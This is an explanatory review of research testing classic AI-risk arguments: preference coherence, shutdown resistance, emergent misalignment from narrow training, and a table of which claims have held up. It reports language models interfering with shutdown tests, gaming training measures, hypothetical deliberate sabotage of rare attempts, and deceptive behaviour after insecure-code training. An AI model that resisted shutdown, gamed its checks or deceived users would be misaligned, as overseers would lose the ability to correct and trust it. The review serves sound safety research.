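These findings are compatible because Mazeika's team asked for one-letter answers and averaged them, which removed the scatter that Hägele's team set out to measure. Suppose a model prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90% of the time. Its average ranking is consistent, although one in five answers on each of the first two pairs contradicts it. Scatter can also build up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the errors, 63% of 100-step tasks will contain at least one error.

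Neither measure fully tests the coherence arguments. Mazeika's team made the models choose A or B, so an even split could mean that a model was indifferent or that it had no way to compare the options. That leaves Thornley's objection about incomplete preferences unanswered. Hägele's measure can make deliberate misbehaviour look random if it is rare. If a model's code passes a test in a share p of attempts, the average error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is p. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in 100 would score 0.99. (This does not explain the rise with longer reasoning, since failing a given test more often lowers the score.)

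Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training goals for those tasks were sound. If a goal is badly specified, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Their study therefore gives some reassurance about models pursuing unintended goals, but little about models gaming the measure they are trained on.

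### Shutdown and self-preservation

In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down before they finished a task. Some researchers see this as early evidence of instrumental convergence, since a model that is switched off cannot complete its task. Others think the instructions were confusing, because the model was told to finish the work and also to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which mattered more.

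Testers can partly separate these explanations by telling the model plainly that shutdown takes priority. If the resistance stops, confusion is the better explanation. If it continues, the model may still have only a strong habit of finishing tasks, which reinforcement would encourage, rather than a general drive to survive.

Surveys of models' preferences give mixed evidence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly, though the researchers caution that this does not show active resistance. Larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, which fits Thorstad's objection that other values can restrain an agent. Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behaviour. When Hägele's team repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it gave a different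 response nearly every time.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models also gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a weaker version of this effect in open models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Conversely, OpenAI reports that adding a small amount of training on beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary mixture improved its model's behaviour well beyond the situations in that training.

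These experiments modestly support the orthogonality thesis. A little extra training can make a capable model behave much worse without removing most of its skills, so those skills do not guarantee good behaviour. But the thesis covers almost any final goal, whereas the experiments produced recognisable kinds of human misconduct. They also measured behaviour, which can change without the model acquiring a new final goal.

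The results count against a different idea, that a trained system's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Training models on one bad habit also gave them related ones, probably because these habits occur together in the human writing the models learned from.

### Which claims have held up

| Claim | Result so far | Reason | Where researchers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting hard on an imperfect measure leads to gaming | Seen in all three kinds of system | The boat agent, over-trained chat models and coding agents all did it | How far better measures can prevent it |
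| Training on a reward produces a system that seeks reward | Held in altered form | It grew during o3's training, but the test on Olmo 3 did not find it | Whether the training or the test explains the difference |
| More capable systems are more coherent | Held in altered form | Average choices became more consistent, but failures on long tasks did not | Whether stated choices or long tasks matter more for risk |
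| People must write human values down | Lost support | Language models learned to judge outcomes from text | Whether a system will act on those judgements |
| A system's goals are like a random draw | Lost support | Training changes related traits together | Whether counting is valid if it allows for what training favours |
| Most goals lead to seeking survival and power | Untested in its strong form | The shutdown tests have several explanations | Whether they show a drive or confused instructions |
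| Training tends to produce schemers | Untested | Højmark's method cannot separate wanting approval from using it to protect another goal | Which goals training favours |
| Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | Mostly untested | Experiments have covered only a few, human-like kinds of behaviour | Whether intelligence includes moral understanding |

The claim about coherence is the hardest to classify. Mazeika and colleagues could reasonably say that it has held unchanged, since larger models came closer to maximising expected utility on several measures. Hägele and colleagues might say that it has lost support, because they found the least consistency on longer tasks, and the dangerous scenarios require a system to pursue one goal through thousands of steps. A better test would track what models try to achieve over long tasks with no single right answer, but researchers would then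 need another way to tell a consistent goal from a series of accidents.

The evidence on gaming is also less varied than it may seem, because all three kinds of system were neural networks that developers had trained to raise a score. The case for expecting gaming from a very different kind of AI rests mainly on the general argument about selection.
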